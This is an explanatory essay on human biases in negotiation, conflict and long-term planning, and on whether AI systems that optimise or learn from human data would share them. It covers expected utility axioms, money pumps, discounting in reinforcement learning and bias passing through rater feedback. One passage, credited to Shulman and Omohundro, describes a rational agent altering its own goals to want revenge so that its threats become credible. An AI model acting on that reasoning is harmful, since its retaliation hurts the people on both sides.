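# Would advanced AI systems avoid the biases that hinder human cooperation and long-term choice?

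## The human biases that hinder cooperation and long-term planning

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in the early 1970s, and researchers have since described dozens of biases. Several of them affect how people cooperate with rivals and provide for the distant future, which people often do badly. People now hand some of their negotiating, advising and planning to AI systems. This raises the questions of whether such systems share the human errors, escape them or make different ones, and whether an agent free of these errors would cooperate more, or look further ahead, than people do. Both questions require an understanding of the human biases, for which the evidence is uneven. Some of the best-known effects have proved smaller than first reported or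 been disputed.

### What counts as an error

Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, say a bias exists when an error is more likely in one direction than in the other. Drivers, for example, overrate their own skill far more often than they underrate it. This distinguishes bias from noise, such as the error of a bathroom scale that reads a little high one day and a little low the next. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, define a bias as a pattern of judgement that departs systematically from a normative rule. Both definitions require a standard for what the right answer would have been.

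The usual rule for choices under risk is expected utility. For each option, the chooser multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the largest total. A person may love risk or hate it, provided their choices are consistent. Kahneman and Renshon recount a pair of questions on which many people's choices are not. In the first, the player has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, which offers either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45. The player must choose before the game starts, and 74 per cent took the $30. In the second, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, and 58 per cent preferred the $45. Both questions offer the same two gambles, since 80 per cent of 25 per cent is 20 per cent. Either preference is acceptable, but it is an error to switch between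 them when only the description changes.

For beliefs, the rule is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should move one's confidence in a hypothesis H:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a government puts the chance that its neighbour is planning an attack at 20 per cent, and then sees the neighbour move troops to the border. A neighbour planning an attack would do that nine times in ten, but a merely nervous one would do it six times in ten. The government should raise its estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 per cent. If it wrongly thinks that a nervous neighbour would move troops only one time in ten, it will raise its estimate to about 69 per cent.

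For choices over time, the rule used here is that discounting should not cause preferences to reverse as time passes. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If the factor is constant, two rewards a month apart keep the same ranking whether the first is due today or in ten years, so a plan made now still looks right when it is time to carry it out.

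Many real disputes fit none of these formulas. For those, Kahneman and Renshon fall back on the opinion of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer, or on the verdict of history. This standard is less rigorous. Historians already know the outcome, and Kahneman and Renshon warn that hindsight makes it easy to find flaws in decisions that turned out badly.

### Biases that get in the way of agreement

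People can value an offer less simply because an opponent made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed calling this reactive devaluation in 1988. In the founding survey, Stillinger and co-authors stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers. When the interviewers credited the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent when they credited it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

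Some drop in an offer's appeal is reasonable when it comes from an adversary, because the adversary's willingness to make it is evidence about whom it favours. Kahneman and Renshon grant that leaders have a duty to be wary of attractive proposals from untrustworthy sources. They also cite a later experiment in which Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians, but the same reasoning applies to that result. A study at Stanford University is harder to explain this way. Students valued plans for divesting from apartheid South Africa, including the one the university later adopted, more highly while the plans were hypothetical. Even so, a suspicious student could have read the announcement as a sign that the university had picked the option that cost it least. None of these designs shows how much of the drop exceeds what Bayes' rule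 would allow.

Negotiators tend to start by assuming that whatever one side gains, the other must lose, which is called fixed-pie bias. Without that assumption, it does not follow that something is bad for one side just because the other wants it. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators arrived expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own, though often they were not. A buyer may care mostly about delivery and a seller mostly about price, so each can give way on the point that matters less to them. Sometimes both sides want exactly the same thing on some point, and a substantial number of negotiators failed to notice even that and settled for a worse deal than was available.

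People unlearn the fixed-pie bias more readily than its reputation suggests. Most of the learning took place within the first few minutes of talking, and those who learned early earned more. The companion paper by Thompson and Hastie, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, used numerical estimates, rating scales and negotiators' spoken thoughts, and again found that people began with a mistaken assumption, which many corrected as they negotiated. *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* (Kern, Brett and colleagues, 2020) argues that the assumption is weaker when people enter talks among several parties than when they enter talks between two.

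Two sides can also agree that a deal is possible but disagree about what would be fair. Babcock and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought they deserved $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 when someone else had worked the ten hours. In the bargaining experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), the size of such gaps strongly predicted how long costly strikes lasted.

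A correlation of that kind doesn't establish the cause, since quarrelsome people might both claim more and settle less. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two co-authors designed an experiment in 1995 to isolate the cause. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the motorcyclist was suing for $100,000. They guessed what a real judge had awarded, said what would be fair, and then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees mounting every five minutes. Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards. People who read without a side have no reason to slant the evidence, so any difference between the groups must come from slanted reading. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less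 often.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. They found an effect in the same direction, but it was so much smaller that a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because the biased weighing of legal arguments accounted for the entire drop in settlements they found.

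Babcock and colleagues also used the accident case to test a remedy, asking half of their business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was $4,676 among pairs who made the list and $21,783 among those who did not. In the first group 4 per cent of pairs (one of 23) failed to settle, against 35 per cent (nine of 26) in the second. The groups were small, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight. The team's earlier finding that merely informing people of the bias had no effect is more telling. Those people expected the other side to show the bias but thought themselves immune.

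Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, also makes concessions harder. In the version of the standard coffee mug experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people who had just received a mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while people choosing between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.50. In disarmament talks, loss aversion would lead each side to weigh the loss of a tenth of its own arsenal more heavily than an equal cut by the other, so a balanced offer would look unfair to both. Researchers still dispute how large the effect is.

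### Why the hawk sounds persuasive

Reactive devaluation and loss aversion are among seven biases from which Kahneman and Renshon draw a broader conclusion. They argue that when one adviser urges a leader toward confrontation and another urges compromise, the usual human biases make the first adviser sound more convincing than is warranted.

That argument depends largely on overconfidence. If each side believes it will probably win, their estimates of success add up to more than 100 per cent, and a war that one side must lose looks attractive to both. Surveys in which most people rate themselves above average are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. In one, 94 per cent of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. But the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011 that most people in a group can rate themselves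 above the median while correctly following Bayes' rule. Most drivers, for example, have never caused a serious accident, and on that evidence each is right to think that he or she is probably one of the better ones. Business founders' forecasts are stronger evidence because they can be compared with results. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, when the true rate was about a third.

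In a wargame run by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues (2006), which Kahneman and Renshon describe, players first ranked themselves against the others. Over six rounds, they chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and divided their country's wealth between arms, infrastructure and cash. Most players were too optimistic, especially those who launched unprovoked attacks, although the link between optimism and attacking was statistically significant only among men.

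People also tend to explain what others do by their character and discount the situation they are in, which social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave participants short essays for or against Fidel Castro and asked what each writer really believed. Participants who knew that the writer had been assigned a side still inferred that the writer privately agreed with it, almost as strongly as those who thought the writer had chosen freely. In the example of the troops at the border, someone making this error forgets that a frightened neighbour would have moved them too. Thinking longer does not reliably help. Kahneman and Renshon report an experiment in which participants who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them.

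The error also reverses when an enemy does something friendly. People tend to attribute the act to circumstances ("they had to do that"), so hostile acts confirm the hawk's view and conciliatory acts don't weaken it. Researchers dispute how general the pattern is. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of a related bias, the supposed tendency to explain one's own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. He found almost no such difference on average, though one did appear for bad outcomes, which matter most in a conflict.

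The 2007 magazine article behind the chapter argued more strongly than the chapter does that biases favour conflict. The blog Overcoming Bias, in *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, summarised the article as holding that all known biases favour hawks. In the chapter, Kahneman and Renshon say that they found no deep reason for the pattern and do not claim that it has no exceptions. The exceptions they mention include overoptimism about peace talks and the excuses that European politicians made for Hitler in the 1930s. Loss aversion could also favour peace, by making a country that is content with what it has reluctant to gamble it on a war. Kahneman and Renshon compiled their list by hand and nobody has counted systematically, so we cannot tell from the list how the balance falls. Groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction, as Carly Wayne, a political scientist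 who tested both with Joshua Kertzer and others, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022).

People can favour their own group without any history of conflict. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted schoolboys in Bristol into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred, and had them divide money between anonymous others. The boys gave more to members of their own group, and some accepted a smaller sum for their group when this widened its lead over the other. Later experiments have reproduced this favouritism many times, but its cause is contested. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that people favour insiders because they expect insiders to return the favour. Favouring one's own group is also the least clear case of an error, because expected utility theory allows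 people to care about whomever they like. A boy who wants his group to get more than the other breaks none of the theory's rules by accepting less money to achieve that.

### Biases about the future

The best-studied bias in choices over time is present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards that makes a person reverse an earlier plan when the reward comes near. The economist Richard Thaler found an early sign of it in 1981, when he asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent, whereas a constant discount factor would give the same rate for all three delays.

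Economists often model present bias with an ordinary discount factor for each period and a single extra weight on everything that is not immediate. Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 0.7 would take 100 now over 120 in a month, because the 120 is worth only 0.7 × 0.99 × 120, or about 83. If both rewards are pushed back by a year, the 100 is worth 0.7 × 0.99¹² × 100, or about 62, and the 120 is worth 0.7 × 0.99¹³ × 120, or about 74, so the person plans to wait for the 120. Twelve months later the first calculation applies again, and the person takes the 100 even though the rewards haven't changed.

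Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. Someone with a monthly factor of 0.8 and no extra weight also takes the 100 today, because 0.8 × 120 is only 96, but that person would make the same choice a year ahead and never reverse it. A person can also be perfectly consistent and still care next to nothing about the next generation. At a constant monthly factor of 0.99, a reward a century away keeps about six millionths of its value.

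The strength of present bias in experiments depends on what people are asked to choose. Choices about money are a poor test because people can borrow before a payment arrives or save it afterward. In a 2015 study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found very little present bias in choices about money, but a clear bias when the same people decided when to do tedious work.

Plans also fail because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own projects even when one knows that similar projects have overrun. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average prediction was only 49 days. The finding has held up well, but it may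 not explain overruns in large public works. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often understate those costs on purpose to win approval. Where they do, the cause is incentives, and better judgement would not prevent it.

Insensitivity to scale means that concern barely grows with the size of what is at stake. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their households would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people value the prevention of catastrophes in the same way, the largest risks will get far less than their share of money and attention. Critics replied that the survey had also described the birds as a share of the population, from much less than 1 per cent up to about 2 per cent, which made the three cases sound alike.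 Similar surveys have found that people offer more when more is at stake, though the increase is often smaller than the numbers would warrant.

Disaster spending offers the clearest political example. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending in 3,141 American counties with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where relief money arrived after a disaster, but spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect. Yet by their estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total when they included later cycles and adjusted for interest and wear on the protective works. Governments responded to this incentive. For every dollar of relief, the federal government spent 28 cents on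 preparedness in the years before the 1988 election and 5 cents in the years before the 2004 election.

Election results don't measure opinions, and voters may care more about the future than their votes suggest. In large national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), a large majority wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also just as likely to pass as other measures. These findings and the election results can both be right, because voters may not know whom to reward. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a flood that never happened gets no coverage. Healy and Malhotra listed this among their possible explanations, alongside shortsightedness. Politicians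 may misread the public as well. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. On this reading, much of the neglect comes from poor information, and only some of it, perhaps a small part, from the way people weigh the future.

### Two games

Researchers usually measure cooperation, in people or in machines, with simple games that have fixed payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the first player's points, then the second player's.

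| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a standard prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both follow this reasoning, without any bias, get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

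Repetition changes the game, because a player can respond to defection by defecting in the next round. But if both players know how many rounds there will be, both should defect in the last one, since no later round allows retaliation. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round, yet people often cooperate for much of such a game.

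A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Ten players each hold ten tokens and privately decide how many to put into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten. If everyone gives everything, the pot of 100 becomes 300 and each player ends with 30, compared with 10 if nobody gives. But each token returns only 0.3 to the player who contributed it, so each player does better by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. A player who keeps all ten while the other nine give all of theirs ends with 37, and the others end with 27 each. Benefiting from others' contributions while contributing nothing is called free-riding. In laboratory versions of the game, people commonly start by giving around half of what they have and give less in later rounds.

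### How a language model learns

The AI systems that researchers now put through these tests are mostly language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of mostly human writing. Each correct continuation becomes a little more probable through small adjustments to billions of numbers inside the model. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the style of the people who wrote similar texts, but it needs post-training to answer questions and follow instructions reliably. Developers usually begin post-training with written examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Human raters then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also set tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution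 or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Heavy use of this last method produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whereas a conversational model answers without such training. Either kind becomes an AI agent when developers give it tools and let it take a series of actions towards a goal. Human writing and preferences therefore shape the model directly in pretraining and in the rating of answers, while checkable tasks reward a correct result however the model reached it.

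## The view that optimised agents would escape human biases

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to escape human biases because biases hinder the systems that have them, and strong optimisation removes whatever hinders a system. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early case for this view. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) considers a system that can understand and rewrite its own program. He argues that it will look for "vulnerabilities", habits that use up its time, energy or materials with no benefit by its own standards. Whatever its original design, removing these will bring it closer to the rational agent of economics textbooks. That agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it wants each outcome, and a separate set of probabilities for what it believes. It picks the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro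 grants that this model describes people badly, but he expects it to describe AI much better.

Omohundro expects machines to get further than people because evolution removes only the errors that an animal's surroundings expose. A bird once mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival, attacked it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had never met a shiny bumper, so evolution had not removed the habit. A self-improving system could search its own reasoning for such weaknesses before anyone exploited them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) adds that the repair must not take too many resources, and his slides for *Minds Making Minds* (2011) acknowledge that full rationality takes too many, so real systems must often be irrational in some respects.

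The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a version of this argument that does not require a system to rewrite itself. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the website Arbital, he argues that many kinds of pressure push an AI towards coherent behaviour, even if nobody is aiming at rationality as such. Programmers who see their AI wasting money will correct it, and training that rewards good results will weaken the wasteful habit. Perfect coherence would take too much computing, so Yudkowsky predicts only that people will be unable to name in advance a costly inconsistency that a highly optimised agent will display.

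Many AI researchers both predict rational agents and aim to build them. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe their field as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They suggest that if the attempt comes close, economists' theories of how to design markets and other rules of interaction may suit AI systems better than they suit people, because those theories assume rational participants.

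### The money pump

This view depends on the claim that inconsistency leaves an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to exchange anything it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash. It pays 1 to swap A for C, another 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. It preferred each new item to the one it gave up, yet it ends up with A again and only 7 in cash. A trader could repeat the cycle until the cash ran out, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

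An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this trap, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). It can foresee that if it accepted the second swap and held B, it would then pay for A, ending up with A and 3 poorer. It prefers to keep C, so it stops after the first swap, having paid 1 for something it wanted.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent holds A and hears three offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the game. The first is to pay 1 and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. If the agent reached the third offer, it would take C. It can foresee this, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A less 1 and B, and it prefers A less 1. So it pays 1 to keep A, which it could have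 kept for free by refusing all three offers.

An agent can fall into a similar trap if its choice between two gambles changes with the description, as people's choices did between the $30 and the $45. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Many people share both preferences. Two ten-sided dice will give a number from 00 to 99. The agent wins $1 million on 90 to 99 if a switch is at A, or $5 million on 91 to 99 if it is at B. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a penny to move it to B. The first die then shows a 9. Now A offers a certain $1 million and B a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back.

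Inconsistency can also waste resources when no trader is there to exploit it. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, moving the money would save more lives. Apart from complications when options are large relative to the budget, the only way to rule out such waste is to choose as if every life had the same price, even if the administrator would refuse to name one.

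### What the axioms prove

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Their theorem concerns preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
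- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers the certain B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers some chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise, whatever C may be.

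An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u, giving a number to every outcome, such that for any prospects X and Y

the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ p(o in X) × u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) × u(o)

where p(o in X) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and each sum runs over all the outcomes. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem, because it shows that a single set of numbers can represent all the agent's choices. The agent need not calculate anything. It only has to choose as if it did. The circular preferences in the money pump break transitivity, and the pair of preferences in the dice example breaks independence.

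The theorem is beyond dispute, but it leaves open whether a real AI system would satisfy the axioms.

### Three premises

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument that advanced AI systems would act as if they maximised expected utility. The argument has three premises. The first, exploitability, is that any agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory could be led into a guaranteed loss by some set of trades. The second, avoidance, is that AI systems at least roughly as capable as people will not be open to such losses. The third, informativeness, is that knowing a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three premises as they stand.

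The argument from exploitability fails for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A. It will pay a penny to escape a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same amount to escape a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, and so on without end. These payments are not a guaranteed loss, though they may seem foolish, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk. Gustafsson defends money pumps for the other three axioms, but finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. Such an agent is also easy to imagine. For example, a system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay to avoid any chance of it.

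The gap over continuity is fairly easy to repair. Bales suggests simply assuming continuity to keep the model simple, while remembering that it is an assumption. His doubts about whether advanced systems would avoid exploitable preferences are more damaging to the forecast. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards survive this because outsiders seldom exploit it. Even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect people from fraudsters who lie to them or skilled investors who profit from knowing more than they do. A developer with limited resources might therefore do better to teach a system more about financial markets than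 to make its preferences more consistent.

Consistency also requires computing power. Nobody can calculate exact expected utilities over a detailed description of the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, considers the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. Bales defends the theory by arguing that a system could still come close to the ideal.

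Saying that an agent maximises utility is uninformative on its own, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. It may be the victim of a money pump, or it may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three, in which case it got what it wanted. To predict what a system will do, we need independent grounds for thinking that it wants some things and not others.

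Bales still thinks that making AI more capable will probably bring it closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it meets often and where others could realistically exploit it. The argument is therefore strongest for errors that cause frequent, measurable losses. Developers would soon notice a money pump in an AI agent that trades all day, but an agent that advises a government in a rare crisis might keep an equally serious error for years.

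Omohundro's starting point faces two further objections. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* argues that he assumes a system already rational enough to start improving itself, which many AI systems may not be. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to build a more capable successor would have some of the same reasons to fear that successor as people do. Yudkowsky's version avoids both objections because developers can apply the pressure themselves.

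### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different axiom, completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes no reference to exploitation, and that the arguments connecting the two rely on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

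A money pump can also exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. An agent with no preference between the album and the egg, with or without a dollar, might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But its preferences never forced it to make either swap, and Thornley shows that it can prevent the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley proves that an agent following this policy never has to act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards from the last one. The philosopher Sami Petersen has since developed the idea into a formal rule of choice, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).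 Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps either.

Bales replies only in a footnote, where he says that Thornley is asking whether AI will really decide by maximising expected utility. His own concern is which model best predicts AI's behaviour, and for that purpose he suspects that the money pump for completeness works, though he does not explain why. He adds that his weaker versions of the argument could work without this money pump, with some changes. Formal models exist that drop both completeness and continuity, though they rule out less.

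Thornley's policy shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself, but whether AI systems will have such gaps depends on how developers train them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that the people who compare pairs of answers during training must generally pick one, and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Such training may produce complete preferences whether or not any argument shows that agents need them, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) already reports coherent value systems in language models.

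### Discounting as a design choice

The four axioms do not say how much a delay should count. Constant discounting adds a rule for that, and a line of algebra shows why it prevents reversals. Writing γ (the Greek letter gamma) for the discount factor, compare 100 at time t with 120 one step later:

100 × γᵗ against 120 × γᵗ⁺¹

Dividing both sides by γᵗ leaves 100 to compare with 120 × γ. Neither amount depends on t, so the passage of time cannot change which is larger.

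Present bias breaks this rule, and a trader can exploit it. If the present-biased person described earlier were due to receive 100 in a year, they would pay 1 now to receive 120 a month after that instead. When the 100 came due, they would pay another 1 to switch back. They would refuse the first exchange only if they foresaw that they would change their mind.

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that strengthen whatever actions lead to reward, usually has constant discounting built in. The agent learns to maximise

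r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The designer chooses γ, and the choice sets how far ahead the agent looks. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight and one 1,000 steps away about 0.004 per cent, so the agent would give up 1 point now only for more than 23,000 points at step 1,000. At 0.999 it would do so for 3. Designers often pick a factor below 1 for technical reasons, because it keeps the sum finite in a task without an end and tends to make learning more stable.

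The same discount factor can cover very different lengths of time, depending on how long a step lasts. A hundred steps last about seven seconds for a program that plays a video game and acts 15 times a second, but more than three months for one that places a single order a day. Developers of language models often apply no discount within a task, but the reward usually comes when the task ends, in which case later events don't affect training.

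### When a falling discount rate is reasonable

One good reason to discount is that a promised reward may disappear before it arrives. If the risk is known and constant, say λ (lambda) a month, the chance that the reward is still there after t months is e^(−λt), which is constant discounting. In 1998 Peter Sozou asked in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* what happens when the risk is unknown. The agent must then average that chance over all the values λ might have. If low risks are more likely than high ones, in the pattern statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the average risk is k, the result is

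1 / (1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, because a reward that has lasted a long time has probably faced a low risk. Psychologists had already found that it fits the choices of people and animals well.

Suppose k is 0.2 a month. The agent takes 100 now over 115 in a month, since 115 / 1.2 is about 96. If both rewards are a year further off, the agent plans to wait for the 115, which is now worth 115 / 3.6, or about 32, while the 100 is worth 100 / 3.4, or about 29. If the rewards survive the year, that is evidence that the risk is low, and by Bayes' rule the agent's estimate falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. The 115 is then worth about 109, so the agent waits as planned. It would reverse its choice only if it ignored this evidence and went back to 0.2. Uncertainty about risk can therefore justify the shape of the discount curve, but it can't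 justify abandoning the plan. Answers like those Richard Thaler collected, with much higher rates for a month than for ten years, therefore don't by themselves prove an error.

William Fedus and colleagues applied Sozou's result to reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). Their agent values its options under many constant discount factors at once, and a weighted average of those values approximates hyperbolic discounting. In a simple test with paths of different lengths and a hidden risk that changed between attempts, it estimated the paths' values more accurately than agents with a single discount factor. On Atari video games, learning with several discount factors often improved a strong existing agent, but the gain did not depend on using hyperbolic values to choose actions. A designer can therefore give an agent constant or hyperbolic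 discounting, and the better choice depends on the risks the agent will face.

### What consistency leaves open

An agent can be consistent and still wrong about the facts. The government that misjudged its neighbour's troop movements applied Bayes' rule correctly but started from a false belief about nervous neighbours. Overconfidence and the fixed-pie assumption can also be false but consistent beliefs. Such beliefs don't expose an agent to a money pump, though events may prove them wrong, and training can correct them where the agent learns often enough how things turned out.

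Consistency places even fewer limits on what an agent cares about. Yudkowsky says it does not settle whether to value one's own happiness above someone else's. It also allows impatience, since discounting the future at a constant rate never reverses a plan, however steep the rate. An agent that cares only about its own score is consistent when it defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A spiteful agent, whose utility is its own gain minus the other side's, is also consistent when it rejects a deal that would bring it 10 and the other side 30, because it values that deal at minus 20.

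Optimisation might even favour some spite. Omohundro describes a case, credited to Carl Shulman, in which a rational agent would want to change its own goals. A threat to retaliate deters nobody if carrying it out would only harm the agent further. The agent might therefore give itself a desire for revenge and prove to others that it has done so, perhaps by letting them inspect its code, as Omohundro suggested in the talk *AI and the Future of Human Morality* (2008). This would make its threat credible, but if the threat failed anyway, the agent would take revenge, harming both sides.

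## The view that models trained on human data inherit human biases

Pretraining rewards a language model for accurately predicting human writing, including the mistakes in it. Many people switch between the $30 and the $45 gambles when only the description changes, and a model that predicts well what people write about both versions will reproduce the switch. Anyone who expects an unbiased model therefore has to explain what removes the biases after pretraining.

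Early tests fitted this view. In 2023 the cognitive scientists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic psychology problems to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Its answers often resembled people's, although small changes in wording could make them much worse. The study also raised the concern that a model may have memorized famous problems and their usual answers. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but this concern applies to much of the later work too.

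### How a bias could pass from people to a model

Models inherit human biases most directly by copying people's choices from text, and this may also be the hardest way to prevent. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers can correct a social bias, such as a stereotype, by balancing the training data, but that cognitive biases are harder to correct because they pervade language.

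People also shape a model by rating its answers. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. If the raters share a bias, the reward model will learn it, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that the language model may reproduce or amplify it. For example, if raters prefer the more cautious of two answers 60 per cent of the time, cautious answers get a slightly higher score, and training the model to maximise its score can lead it to give cautious answers almost every time. Working conditions might bias many raters in the same direction, though *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) offers this only as a plausible, testable hypothesis.

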